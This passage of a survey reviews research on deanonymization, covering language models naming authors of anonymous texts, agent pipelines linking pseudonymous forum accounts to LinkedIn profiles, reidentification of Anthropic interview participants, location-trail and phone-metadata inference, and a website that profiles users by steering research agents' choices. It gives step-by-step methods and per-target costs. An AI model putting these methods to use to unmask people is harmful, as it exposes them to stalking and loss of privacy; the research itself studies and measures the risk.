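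The choice of rival candidates also changed the result. For each paper, Gloire and Mitra built a shortlist of the names the model was most confident in, adding names until they made up half of its total confidence.

| Who the other four candidates were | Average shortlist | Shortlist included the author | Random shortlist of that size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random researchers | 1.8 names | 84% | 36% |
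| Similar researchers, from one academic database | about 2 names | 62% | 39% |
| Similar researchers, from a second database | 2.8 names | 51% | 56% |

The last column is the average length of the shortlist divided by five. The second database supplied the other candidates whose research overlapped most closely with the author's, and with those candidates the model did no better than chance. An abstract evidently reveals its author's specialism but gives a model of that generation little else to distinguish candidates who share it.

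### Why confidence matters

Average accuracy understates the danger to people a model does recognise, because the model's confidence often indicates which of its answers are correct. Desai and colleagues compared stated confidence with accuracy on the 3,143 public texts (papers, stories, Reddit comments and journal reviews).

| Model | Accuracy, all answers | Answers with at least 25% confidence | Accuracy of those answers | Wrong with at least 80% confidence, as a share of all answers |
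| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 27.0% | 25.0% | 86.6% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 16.9% | 18.1% | 76.2% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 14.8% | 26.7% | 52.6% | 3.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.9% | 16.0% | 52.2% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.4% | 72.0% | 7.4% | 5.1% |

Nearly three in four of Fable 5.2's answers are wrong, but its confidence helps to pick out the correct ones. It gives a confidence of at least 25% for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those are right. They correctly name the authors for about 22% of all the texts, which is four-fifths of everything the model got right. Such a low threshold works because the Claude models understate their confidence. DeepSeek's model overstates its confidence, which is useless for filtering its answers.

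The 87% depends on who is in the sample, because of the base rates discussed earlier. A model is much more likely to know people who write journal reviews, research papers and magazine stories than members of the general public. Fable 5.2 gave a wrong name with at least 25% confidence on about 3.4% of the texts. If recognisable writers were ten times rarer and this error rate stayed the same, correct names would fall to about 2.2% of texts, and only about 39% of the names above the threshold would be right. A higher threshold would help, since wrong answers at 80% confidence or more are very rare.

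A model can also attribute an imitation to the person imitated. Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 write two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit accounts, given only the username and forum, and then asked it who wrote them. For 74 of the 166 accounts that it knew well and had identified from genuine comments, it attributed its own imitation to the real user. The study did not test whether people would be fooled, but a model's attribution would be weak evidence of authorship for anyone prominent enough for a model to imitate.

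### When the attacker has candidates

An attacker often has information besides the text, such as a list of possible authors. ICML's list of its 2020 reviewers, for example, is public. When Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 the 3,672 names on it, the model's accuracy on a subset of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%. Some reviewers had opted out of the list, so the highest possible score was 84%, and the model correctly named about nine in ten of the reviewers it could have identified.

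Older models were much worse at choosing among candidate authors, even with help. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Boyang Zhang and Yang Zhang, 2026) describes an agent, built on the 2025 model GPT-4.1, that tries to identify who wrote a news article. The agent extracts facts such as the article's topic and date, looks for possible authors, compares the article with samples of their work and reports which features pointed to the author. For the comparison, ordinary software first measures aspects of style such as vocabulary, sentence length, punctuation and reading difficulty, and the model uses these numbers to judge how likely it is that the same person wrote both texts. Without the numbers and with few samples, the model kept judging any two articles to be different in style.

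The agent did best when it had to decide whether one named journalist had written an article. Half the test articles were by that journalist. With 500 earlier articles to learn from, the agent reached an F1 score of 0.827, against about 0.5 for chance. With ten articles it reached 0.674, and beyond about 300 it hardly improved. Vocabulary measures alone scored 0.728, the best of any single group of measures. The score fell to 0.595 when the agent had to tell three target journalists apart from each other and from everyone else, and to 0.363 with ten target journalists.

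A test in which half the articles are the target's makes the agent's flags look more reliable than they would be if the target had written a smaller share. If precision and recall on the test were both about 0.83, the agent would wrongly flag about 17% of other people's articles. If only one article in a hundred were the target's, about one flag in twenty would be correct.

Without a named suspect, the agent rarely identified the author. When it used web search to list twenty possible authors, the list included the right one for 1.2% of articles, and the agent never named the right author. With a database of journalists' past articles prepared in advance, the list included the right author 78% of the time, but the agent ranked that author first for only 7.8% of articles and in its top three for 15.6%. News articles are probably a hard test, since editors smooth out writers' individual habits,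 and the study tested only news articles. Nobody has run a model as strong as Fable 5.2 on the same articles.

*De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution* (Lirui Zhang and Huishuai Zhang, 2026) describes a method that takes one anonymous text and a large pool of other texts, and ranks those most likely to share its author, without using author names. A small model turns every text into a list of numbers, and the system keeps the texts whose numbers are closest to those of the anonymous text. A language model then compares the remaining texts in small groups and picks the most likely match from each. The chosen texts go into new groups until a short list remains. The system repeats this tournament several times with different groupings and adds up the scores, so that one bad judgement does not permanently eliminate the right text.

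They tested it on 147,367 reviews from another machine learning conference, ICLR, which publishes its reviews without the reviewers' names. Nobody outside the conference can check the answers, so nine volunteers submitted reviews they had written and reported whether the system had found others of theirs. At least one appeared in the top five results in 28% of cases and in the top twenty in 44%, compared with 0.03% and 0.13% for random selection.

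The 44% represents eleven successes in only 25 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 63%. An attempt also counted as a success if at least one of the twenty listed texts was correct. Most of the list would be other people's work, and an attacker would have no volunteer to identify the right review.

Scores on public collections were much higher. On a set of blog posts by 1,500 people, the top twenty results included another post by the same writer 94% of the time. On emails from the energy company Enron, the figure was 88%. These searches were easier because each blogger had ten posts in the collection and each Enron employee had fifty emails, while a reviewer may have written only a handful of reviews in a year. Bloggers and office workers also return to the same subjects, so some matches may reflect topic more than style. Without the elimination rounds, the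 figure for blogs dropped to 68%.

Matching two anonymous reviews gives an attacker more text by the same person, though it doesn't reveal who that person is. If the person signed one of the matched texts or carelessly left an identifying detail in it, that text could identify the author of all of them.

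## Linking pseudonymous accounts to people

The models that could name an author from a single text mostly recognised people who had already published a lot. An attacker can still identify a less prolific writer by comparing details from an anonymous account with information about named people from other sources. For example, a forum user who mentions a city and a former employer may have a LinkedIn profile that lists both.

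Researchers treat linking accounts to people as a matching problem. The attacker starts with one profile (the query) and a pool of candidates, and either picks a candidate or abstains. The query can be a pseudonymous account and the candidates named people, or the reverse, as when a stalker knows a woman's name and wants to find her account. If both sides are pseudonymous, a match shows that one person runs both accounts.

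Linking a pseudonymous account to a person gets harder as the number of candidates grows, and as it becomes less likely that the right person is among them. A good method therefore has to abstain when no candidate matches well enough.

### The Netflix Prize

In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, offered a million dollars for a better way to predict which films its customers would like. For the contest, it published about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers, roughly an eighth of its customers, with the names removed. Netflix assured customers that even if they knew all their own ratings, they probably couldn't reliably find those ratings in the data.

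Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that a stranger could do it with a handful of ratings. Their attacker knows a few films that someone has watched, roughly what she thought of them and roughly when she rated them. He compares this with every record in the data:

Score(r) = Σᵢ wᵢ · Sim(aᵢ, rᵢ), with wᵢ = 1 / log nᵢ

Here aᵢ is what the attacker knows about film i, rᵢ is the rating and date in record r, and Sim is higher when the two are closer. The weight wᵢ is larger for films with a smaller nᵢ, the number of subscribers who rated the film. A film rated by 100 people has two and a half times the weight of one rated by 100,000.

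The attacker then checks how far the best record stands out from the rest:

(best score − second-best score) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of all the scores. If the result is 1.5 or less, he abstains.

Narayanan and Shmatikov's method identified 99% of records from eight ratings, two of which could be completely wrong, with dates accurate to within 14 days. For 68% of records, two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough. When they deleted the right record and ran the method again, it nearly always correctly returned no match.

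In these tests, the attacker's knowledge came from the Netflix records. A real attacker needs an outside source, so the researchers tried the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where people rate films publicly, often under their own names. The site's terms restricted automated collection, so the researchers looked at only a few dozen users. The best-matching Netflix record scored 28 standard deviations above the second-best for one user and 15 for another. For nearly all the others, the gap was no more than 2.

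One of the two Netflix records included ratings of films about Noam Chomsky and the Iraq war, from which the researchers inferred the man's politics. His public IMDb ratings hadn't revealed his politics. Both matches are very probably right, but nobody confirmed them, and the sample was too small to show how many subscribers an attacker could have identified this way.

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated the Netflix test with general-purpose agents, which received a plain description of the task instead of a purpose-built algorithm. Each pool was much smaller, with 1,000 subscribers, and always included the target. With eight known ratings, GPT-5 found 99.0% of the targets and the 2008 method found up to 98.8%. With only two, GPT-5 found 79.2%, while the 2008 method found 56.0% or 60.2%, depending on how much error in the dates it allowed. Claude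 4.5 found 53.3%, but its score varied widely from one sample of subscribers to another. When the data are already in neat columns, a language model adds little unless very little is known about the target.

### From ratings to free text

The Netflix attack works because the same films appear in both databases, whereas ordinary writing has no such shared items. Someone may write on a forum that she did payments software in Leeds until her twins arrived, while her LinkedIn profile lists an employer, a job title and two dates. A person can see that the two might describe the same woman, but they share no fields that a matching algorithm could compare.

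An attacker could look for a technical flaw instead of reading everything himself. Lermen and colleagues cite researchers who exploited the way an economics forum generated its usernames to recover the IP addresses behind 66% of the posts.

Their own method, published in February 2026, has four stages.

1. **Extract.** The input is everything an account has posted, and the output is a summary of the facts in it that could help to identify the person.
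2. **Search.** The input is the summary of the query and the summaries of all the candidates. The output is a shortlist of the most similar candidates.
3. **Reason.** A language model takes the shortlist and returns the likeliest match, or none.
4. **Calibrate.** The input is the proposed match and the output is a score for how likely it is to be right. The attacker abstains when the score is below a threshold he has chosen.

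Raising the threshold produces fewer names, but each one is more likely to be right. The researchers therefore report recall at a fixed precision, which is the share of people the method correctly identifies when the threshold is set so that, for example, 99% of its answers are right.

For comparison, they adapted the Netflix method to each task. To match forum accounts to professional profiles, they had a language model convert the posts into a fixed list of 332 attributes, such as cities, companies and programming languages. The older method therefore also relied partly on a language model, but a fixed list leaves out most of what makes a person unusual.

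### An agent on the open web

In the first experiment, Lermen and colleagues studied 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, web links and usernames. An agent with web search then had to identify each person without a list of candidates.

It named 226 of them correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, a precision of 90%. It abstained on 86, which leaves one unaccounted for. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars, so an attacker could try all of the roughly 89,000 active Hacker News accounts for about $90,000 to $360,000, which a government or a large company could afford. A stalker has only one account to try, and once he has a name he can compile a fuller dossier.

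The agent did worse on two small groups of Reddit users. Among 25 academics, it named 13 correctly and five wrongly. Among 36 people who had asked for advice on their CVs, it named nine correctly and one wrongly, and abstained on the rest. Lermen and colleagues suggest that many of the job seekers had discussed software engineering only in general terms, without mentioning a distinctive employer or project.

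The Hacker News summaries still contained employers, universities, hobbies and colleagues' names, which is more than many pseudonymous people reveal. The researchers say these profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. They also couldn't tell how much of the result came from the agent and how much from the search engine it used.

### Finding a named person's account

To measure the method more precisely, Lermen and colleagues reversed the search, starting from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looking for each person's account in a fixed pool of about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. They had removed direct identifiers from the accounts, and every profile had a match in the pool.

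| Method | Recall at 90% precision | At 98% | At 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adapted Netflix method | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search only | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| All four stages | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

The 0.1% is one person out of 987. At the strictest setting, the full method found about 445 people and gave four or five wrong answers. If relaxed to 90% precision, it would find about 90 more people but make about 55 more mistakes.

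The reasoning stage matters most when the attacker wants to be nearly certain. Similarity alone usually puts the right account on the shortlist, but it doesn't reliably show whether the top candidate is the right person or another programmer with a similar career.

Recall fell slowly as the pool grew. At 90% precision, it was 68.3% with 1,000 candidates, 63.2% with 10,000 and 55.2% with 89,000. The measurements lie close to a straight line,

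recall (%) ≈ 98.35 − 8.88 · log₁₀ N

where N is the number of candidates, so each tenfold increase costs about nine percentage points. The paper also gives a recall of 33.0% at 99% precision with 89,000 candidates, against 45.1% in the table above, and does not explain the difference.

Extending the line gives a recall of about 45% with a million candidates and 27% with 100 million. In *AI Security Researchers Getting Better at Crying Wolf About Privacy*, flyingpenguin objects that the second figure lies three orders of magnitude beyond the data, and that a crowded pool would contain many more near-matches. The objection is fair, because a hundred million people include many programmers who share an employer, a city and a hobby, and nobody has tested whether recall still declines gently when they are all in the pool.

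### How much a person has shared

The method did far worse when it could use only opinions about films. Lermen and colleagues took 9,781 Reddit users who had posted in 2024 in both the main film forum and at least one of five smaller ones. They treated each user's posts in the main forum as one account and those in the smaller forums as another. A language model turned each account's posts into a list of films with ratings and dates, and the method tried to pair the accounts using only these lists.

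Overall, it matched 8.5% of users at 90% precision and 2.8% at 99%. The adapted Netflix method, given the same lists, matched almost nobody. The match rate varied widely with the number of films a user had mentioned in both places.

| Films mentioned on both sides | Users | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 2–4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
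| 5–9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 17.0% |

Two ratings were enough to single out most Netflix subscribers in a far larger pool, so film preferences can be very revealing. Matching on Reddit probably worked less well because the data was less precise. Netflix recorded an exact score and date for each film. On Reddit, the language model had to estimate the score from the tone of a comment, and a person may discuss one film several times over many months. The researchers also left out anyone who had not mentioned at least one film in both places, whom the method could never have matched.

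People are much easier to match when they write about their whole lives. In another test, the researchers divided the Reddit histories of 5,000 people into an earlier and a later part, each with at least 100 comments, and discarded the year in between. They placed the later parts among 10,000 candidates. The full method matched 67.3% of people at 90% precision and 38.4% at 99%. The older method, which compared the forums each person had posted in, matched 0.4% and 0.2% at those precision levels.

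### When most accounts have no match

In all of these pools, the right answer was there to find. A stalker who searches Hacker News for a particular woman usually doesn't know whether she has an account, and most people don't. Lermen and colleagues examined this by adding 5,000 Reddit accounts with no match to the test of divided histories. If π is the share of queries that have a match, then

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR)

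The true positive rate (TPR) is the recall. FMR is the share of matchable accounts for which the method picks the wrong candidate, and FPIR is the share of unmatchable accounts for which it picks any candidate. This formula adds one kind of mistake to the precision formula from the first section.

They report that the method, without its final calibration stage, still has a recall of about 9% at 90% precision when only one account in 10,000 has a match. They call this trend surprising, and conjecture that such attacks would identify some people even where matches are very rare.

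The test is too small to support that. Only 100 accounts in every million would have a match, and at 9% recall the method would find nine of them.

To keep 90% precision, the method could then give at most one wrong answer per million. A test with 5,000 unmatchable accounts cannot measure a rate that low. The result means only that the method made no mistakes on those 5,000 at its strictest setting.

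By the rule of thumb given earlier, the true rate of such mistakes could be as high as 0.06%. Precision would then be about 1.5%, or some 65 wrong answers for every right one. An attacker who has reason to expect a match could trust the results much more. If one account in ten had a match, precision would be about 94% even at that error rate.

### The scientists in the interview transcripts

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that its AI had conducted with professionals about how they use AI. The professionals included 125 scientists, who each described a recent research project. Anthropic had redacted some details, and three groups of researchers then tried to identify the scientists.

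| Researchers | Transcripts they tried | Matches they accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Li | 24 | 6 |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 | 9 |
| Ko and colleagues | Not stated | 6 |

The first study was *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026). A language model picked out the 24 transcripts that mentioned published work, and an agent searched for the publications. The agent rated its confidence in seven matches as "very high". Li compared the transcripts with the publications and accepted six of the seven. The seventh project was probably still under review, though the agent had found papers by largely the same authors. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

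Li's six matches are to publications, which do not always identify one person. A thesis has one author, so a match to it identifies the interviewee, but a match to a paper with five authors leaves five candidates.

Lermen and colleagues accepted nine of the eleven names their agent proposed and rejected two because the transcript contradicted the person's academic profile. This check catches a wrong name only if the transcript contradicts that person's profile, and two people in the same laboratory could both fit. The researchers say they cannot fully verify their count or Li's.

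Ko and colleagues also counted six, but couldn't tell whether they were the same six as Li's because nobody has published the names. Only the participants, or perhaps Anthropic, could settle this. A reasonable estimate from the three counts is 5% to 7% of the 125 scientists, but that could be too high if the checkers were easily persuaded, or too low if the agents missed people whom newer models would find.

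Li asked Anthropic to withdraw the data, at least temporarily, and to ask participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts and had been advised not to share identifying details if they wanted anonymity. It described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". By 8 January 2026 it had only clarified the description of the consent. Some of the scientists had criticised colleagues or admitted doubts about their own technical skills, which they may not have wanted their colleagues to read. Li adds that the risk of identification grows with time, because projects unpublished at the time of the interview will appear in print.

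Ko and colleagues gave an agent 30 ChatGPT conversations with the names, email addresses and file paths masked, and it named one person. They could confirm that the name was right because the conversations came from their own group of at most 12 people. They also tried search histories that AOL, an internet company, published in 2006 without names. From 40 histories with recurring places, jobs or interests, the agent proposed ten names that the researchers could corroborate from public sources. They had chosen the 40 for their rich detail, and they say that cases like these cannot show how often an attacker would succeed in practice.

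### Does practical obscurity still hold?

Lermen and colleagues conclude that the practical obscurity of pseudonymous users "no longer holds". That obscurity never protected anyone from a pursuer with enough time. In *Warning*, wjamesau recalls hearing about a woman hiding from an abusive husband. She had once mentioned on Facebook that she played an online game, and he worked out her username and stalked her there. The tests show that similar detective work now costs a few dollars, at least when the target has written many specific things under one name. They are much less informative about people who write little or are careful about what they post.

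It is hard to check whether a model has linked an account to the right person. A researcher cannot confirm the identity of someone who has successfully hidden it, and trying to would be unethical. Lermen and colleagues therefore used people who had linked their own accounts, and single accounts that the researchers had split in two. The people in the first group weren't hiding their identities. In the second, both halves came from one person behaving naturally on one site, whereas someone with a secret account may use it to write about different things. A reader made a similar point in a comment on the researchers' summary, and another replied that the redacted interviews came closest to a proper test.

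The researchers accept that recall may be lower for ordinary users than in their tests. They argue that the rate of wrong answers should stay the same, because a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to guess wrongly more often about a typical profile. Even so, precision would fall along with recall. In the LinkedIn test at 99% precision, the method answered wrongly for about 0.46% of queries. If it correctly identified only 1% of more careful people and still answered wrongly for 0.46%, about 69% of its answers would be right.

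flyingpenguin argues that people who really need pseudonymity already treat their online personas as constructions, and that a few false details about place and work would ruin the method. The blog post offers no experiment to support this, and Lermen and colleagues didn't test it either. A few false details might not outweigh hundreds of true ones, and they do nothing about old posts that others have already copied.

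The same critic asks whether the models had memorised these users. Lermen and colleagues reply that extra reasoning improved the results, which memory alone wouldn't explain, and that the danger to privacy is the same either way. Neither reply is fully convincing. Desai and colleagues found that extra reasoning also helps a model recognise people it knows slightly from its training. And if memory helped, the tests overstate the danger to people who keep their forum and LinkedIn profiles separate, because the training text doesn't show their real names beside their forum accounts, as it may for people who link the two.

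Willison (2026) gives a little evidence on the other side from everyday use. In *Profiling Hacker News users based on their comments*, he describes using a language model to see what sort of person he is arguing with. He hadn't seen it guess a real name in any profile except his own. He wasn't asking it to identify anyone, though, so this shows only that the model doesn't tend to name people without being asked.

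Joshua Swanson, one of the researchers, told wjamesau that any forum where people write enough text is potentially vulnerable, and advised using new accounts for truly sensitive posts. The film results support this advice, since users with one film in common were hard to match. But the divided Reddit histories show that after 100 comments or more, a new account can reveal enough about its owner for the method to link it to the old one.

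## Location trails, phone sensors and other behavioural records

People who never post online still leave records. The phone company logs their calls, apps store where their phone has been, and the bank records their purchases. The times at which a programmer saves changes to shared software can reveal their time zone. Researchers inferred personal facts from records like these long before language models existed, and two of the older results show how much can be learned with simple methods.

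### Telephone records

In 2016 Jonathan Mayer, Patrick Mutchler and John Mitchell of Stanford University published a study of telephone metadata. Their Android app copied the call and text logs of 823 volunteers. *The secret things you give away through your phone metadata* (Akpan, 2016) reports a total of 251,788 calls and 1,234,231 texts. The app recorded the numbers at both ends, the time, and the length of each call or text, but none of the words.

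The researchers first took 30,000 phone numbers at random and matched 32% of them to a person or business using only Facebook, Yelp and Google Places. Adding a $19.95 public records service and 70 minutes of Google searches raised the share to 82%, presumably on a smaller sample, since nobody could search for thousands of numbers in that time.

Once the researchers had matched phone numbers to names, inferring sensitive facts took little skill. One volunteer had a long call from a cardiology group, spoke briefly to a medical laboratory, took short calls from a drugstore and rang a hotline for people who wear a heart monitor. The researchers concluded that this person had an irregular heartbeat, and later confirmed it. They also confirmed that another volunteer had bought a rifle, which they had inferred from frequent calls to a gun dealer and to a manufacturer's support line, according to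 Stanford News' *Stanford computer scientists show telephone metadata can reveal surprisingly sensitive personal information* (2016). A third volunteer had called a hotline for a drug that doctors prescribe only for multiple sclerosis.

These selected cases show that call records can reveal an illness, but not how often such a guess would be right across all 823 people. The researchers did measure accuracy for romantic partners, using Facebook to check their guesses. They identified the partner 80% of the time from the volume of calls and 76% of the time from the number of texts. They also estimated that the US National Security Agency, which could then examine anyone within two calls of a suspect, would reach about 25,000 people from a single starting point.

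Most of the health information came from knowing who was on the other end of the call. A specialist clinic's phone number is almost as informative as a sentence about the illness, and a web address can be too.

### Four points in place and time

De Montjoye, Verleysen and colleagues (2013), in *Unique in the Crowd*, studied fifteen months of location records for 1.5 million mobile phone users. Although the records gave each person's position only to the hour and the nearest antenna, four points in place and time singled out 95% of the people. Making the data coarser gave little protection, because uniqueness fell only with about the tenth root of the resolution.

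Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, answered the objection that the figure was high only because the data covered so few people. They measured unicity, which for p known points is

ε(p) = (people whose trail is the only one containing p points drawn at random from it) / (all people in the data)

In three months of records for a million people, two points singled out 69% of people, three points 93% and four points 98%. A critic, El Emam, had estimated that four points would single out only about 1% of people in a dataset of some 20 million. Farzanehfar and colleagues tested his method on a case with a known answer. From a sample of 200,000 people, it predicted that two points would single out 30% of a million people, but the true figure was about 70%.

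In one model, four location points single out an estimated 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million. That figure is an extrapolation, and the guaranteed minimum derived in the same work is 22% with four points and 87% with five. The derivation also assumes that people move independently of one another, which couples and families don't.

Researchers have measured the same property in credit card histories, travel card records and lists of installed apps. As with the hospital data that Sweeney studied, an attacker still needs a way to link the unique record to a name.

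### From a trail to a name

The obvious way to identify someone from a location trail is through their home address. In 2007 John Krumm took two weeks of GPS positions from 172 drivers, estimated where each lived and looked the address up in a free telephone directory. He identified about 5% of them by name. Only 1.2% of the positions resolved to the right home address, and the directory had no entry for 43% of the addresses that drivers reported.

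Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, gave the same job to language model agents. They recruited 43 people in Switzerland who agreed to the attempt, and simulated three weeks of phone positions around each person's real home and workplace, adding invented leisure stops as noise. The system works in three phases.

1. It finds where the phone spends its nights and its working days.
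2. It turns those places into addresses and checks an official register for the number of homes in the building. If there are too many, it can stop there.
3. Agents search public directories, company websites and social media for a person who fits both addresses, then decide whether the evidence is strong enough to give a name.

Thees and colleagues searched the web themselves, knowing the right answers, to establish who was identifiable at all.

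| What the researchers' own search could establish | People | Agents gave a name | Agents gave a household | Agents gave up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The person | 25 | 18, all correct | 2 | 5 |
| Only the household | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Neither | 16 | 1, wrong | 1, wrong | 14 |

The agents therefore named 42% of all the participants and 72% of the identifiable ones, and 18 of the 19 names were right. With so small a sample, the true share of correct names could plausibly be as low as 74%. Each attempt took 17 minutes and cost $2.24 on average. Journalists have obtained a data broker's file with positions from 12 million American phones. At $2.24 each, trying to identify the owner of every phone in the file would cost about $27 million.

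It is unclear how much of the improvement on Krumm's 5% comes from language models, because Thees and colleagues didn't test a conventional program on the same trails. The first phase is ordinary counting, which Krumm could also do, and maps and online directories have improved greatly since 2007. The simulated trails were built around the two places that matter most, while real positions may be noisier. Switzerland also has a public residential register, which listed 19 of the 43 people. The agents' advantage is probably in the last phase, which involves reading varied web pages and judging whether two mentions of a name refer to the same person.

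An attacker who already has earlier trails from the candidates does not need to search the web. *GCN-TULHOR* (Gupta, Tran and colleagues, 2025) matched anonymous trails to known users with a specialised network that takes into account which places are near each other. The network beat three adapted language models of up to 12 billion parameters, but the best conventional classifiers, which rely on how often each person visits each place, did as well in some tests. The network also recovered some of the identifying signal after the researchers blurred the locations.

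### Location diaries written out as text

A language model can infer little from a list of coordinates, so the usual approach is to look up each stop on a map and write the trail as a diary. *LLMs for Human Mobility* (2026), a survey, explains that language models are still appealing for this work because many questions about movement depend on what a place is for and what people do there, which numbers capture badly.

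*HiCoTraj* (Xie, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) turned the location records of 6,000 people into text for a language model. Each stop was listed with its date, start and end times, venue name and type of activity, such as "Tuesday, 12:05–12:50, Green Door Café, meal". The text also included weekly figures, such as the average number of outings on weekdays and at weekends. Without any labelled examples, the model first listed the facts, then described the person's habits, and finally chose an age group, an income band and a level of education.

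| Attribute | Options | Random guess | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age | 4 | 25.0% | 44.2% | 36.6% |
| Income | 6 | 16.7% | 29.3% | 28.5% |
| Education | 5 | 20.0% | 25.4% | 23.8% |

These scores are poor, and accuracy makes them look better than they are. Mistral's F1 score for income, averaged so that every band counts equally, was 13%. A program that always guessed the same band would score about 7.5% if that band held 29% of the people. Leaving out either of the first two reasoning steps reduced accuracy by less than half a percentage point. A conventional network trained on labelled diaries seems to have done considerably better on income and education, though its accuracy fell as the researchers reduced the training data.

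The people were also simulated, although the paper's abstract calls the data real-world. Both models were small, and a stronger one would probably infer more from a real person's diary, which might record visits to a mosque every Friday or a dialysis clinic three times a week. Xie and colleagues didn't test whether the models could infer religion or illness.

The trails themselves may reveal little about some attributes. *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?* (2026) reports an attempt to infer personal facts from 5,000 location trails with a classifier. Given one person with above-median income and one without, the classifier ranked them correctly about 71% of the time. For gender, age and type of job, it ranked pairs correctly 55% to 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

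### Phone sensors and depression

Phones also record how much their owners walk, how long they sleep and how often they unlock the screen. *A Comparative Study of Traditional Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Large Language Models* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one week of such data could predict how depressed and anxious a person would be a week later. The data came from 215 students at Dartmouth College and was collected between 2017 and 2022. The students regularly answered a short questionnaire that classed them as normal, mild, moderate or severe. Only 4% of the 24,778 samples were severe.

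Conventional models received the numbers directly. For the language models, the researchers gave each measurement a readable name and a unit, and wrote the values as a table with one row per day or week. The language models did best with the least detailed table, which held weekly averages of five broad categories such as sleep and social time.

| Method | Accuracy | F1, each level counting equally | Severe cases found | Severe warnings that were right |
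| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always answering "normal" | 55.2% | 17.8% | 0% | None given |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.7% | 44.1% | 38% | 44% |
| Logistic regression | 61.5% | 50.0% | 66% | 32% |
| Transformer trained on the sensor data | 64.2% | 58.1% | 49% | 92% |

Logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted measurements, beat GPT-4.1 on both overall scores. So did a small Transformer (the type of network that underlies language models) trained only on the sensor data.

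Without labelled examples, GPT-4.1 classified nearly every student as mildly distressed, and two of the three Qwen3 models classified everyone as normal. The models' scores rose to about 44% only when Feng and colleagues added a few labelled examples, either recent or similar to the case being classified. All four models then scored within a tenth of a percentage point of one another, although the Qwen3 models differed greatly in size. This would happen if the models mostly repeated the labels in the examples, but the researchers didn't test that explanation. They also tried converting the measurements directly into the internal form that a language model uses for words, but this method scored only 24%.

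The successful methods depended heavily on knowing the person, which is the most important detail for privacy. Every student in the test also appeared in the training data, with earlier questionnaire answers, and the best models received the student's identity. Adding identity raised the neural networks' F1 scores by more than 30 percentage points, which is most of their lead over always answering "normal". The Transformer and a simpler network had identical results on severe cases, possibly because both had mainly learned which students were often severely distressed. An employer or data broker with only a stranger's sensor data would probably do much worse.

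This study treats sleep as a clue rather than something to infer. Feng and colleagues cite earlier work in which conventional models predicted the next day's stress, mood and health from wrist-sensor data with moderate success. The language models they tested are well behind today's best, but the bigger ones did no better than the smaller ones, so there is no sign that scale alone would improve the results.

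### The adverts a person sees

Language models do much better when the record contains words and pictures. In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen (2025) gave off-the-shelf models records of more than 435,000 adverts that Facebook showed to 891 people. The models inferred party preference, employment status and education more accurately than strong guesses based on census data. They did at least as well as human judges, at 1/223 of the cost and in 1/52 of the time.

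Facebook's software chooses adverts according to how it expects each person to respond, so the adverts contain information about that person. The model can use the adverts to infer facts about them without access to Facebook's own data. Anyone who can see the adverts, such as the maker of a browser extension, could in principle do the same.

### The choices an AI agent makes

When a person asks an agent to research something, the pages the agent visits depend on the question. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) studied what an observer on the network, such as an internet provider, can infer by seeing only which internet addresses the agent contacts and when. Research agents visit 70 to 140 different domains for a task, and from this distinctive pattern the researchers recovered more than 73% of what they call the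 functional and domain knowledge in users' prompts. Running the agent on one's own computer doesn't prevent this, because the agent still has to visit the sites.

*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, November 2026) assumes an observer who runs a website and can place a link to it on a page that the user's agent visits. The observer needs no access to the network, doesn't know the user's question and can't see the agent's visits to other sites. The site offers a few references on different subjects, records which one the agent opens, and then offers narrower choices within that subject. A language model infers the user's likely question from the sequence of choices, and builds a profile of the user from several such questions.

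In one example, an agent is trying to find out why influenza can be deadlier than COVID-19 in children. A site offers it a choice between clinical outcomes and biological mechanisms, and it picks mechanisms. It then picks immune response over the development of the disease. The agent never sends the user's question to the site, and each choice is a sensible step in the research.

Liang and colleagues tested four agents, including OpenAI's Codex, with three models: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The tasks were 500 questions from Stack Exchange and 378 conversation turns from 26 personas with written lists of personal facts. They compared the main concepts in each reconstructed question with those in the original, and the reconstructed profiles with the lists.

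| | Stack Exchange questions | Persona conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs that produced a usable trail | 94% | 83% |
| F1 for the concepts in the question | 89% | 79% |
| F1 for facts in the user's profile | Not tested | 80% |

The F1 scores leave out the runs with no usable trail. Counting those runs as zero would lower the concept scores to roughly 84% and 66%. The agent's choices supply the information, because the F1 score fell to about 10% when the researchers replaced them with random ones in a test on Codex. Among the persona conversations, health questions were the easiest to recover, at 89%, and household questions the hardest, at 44%.

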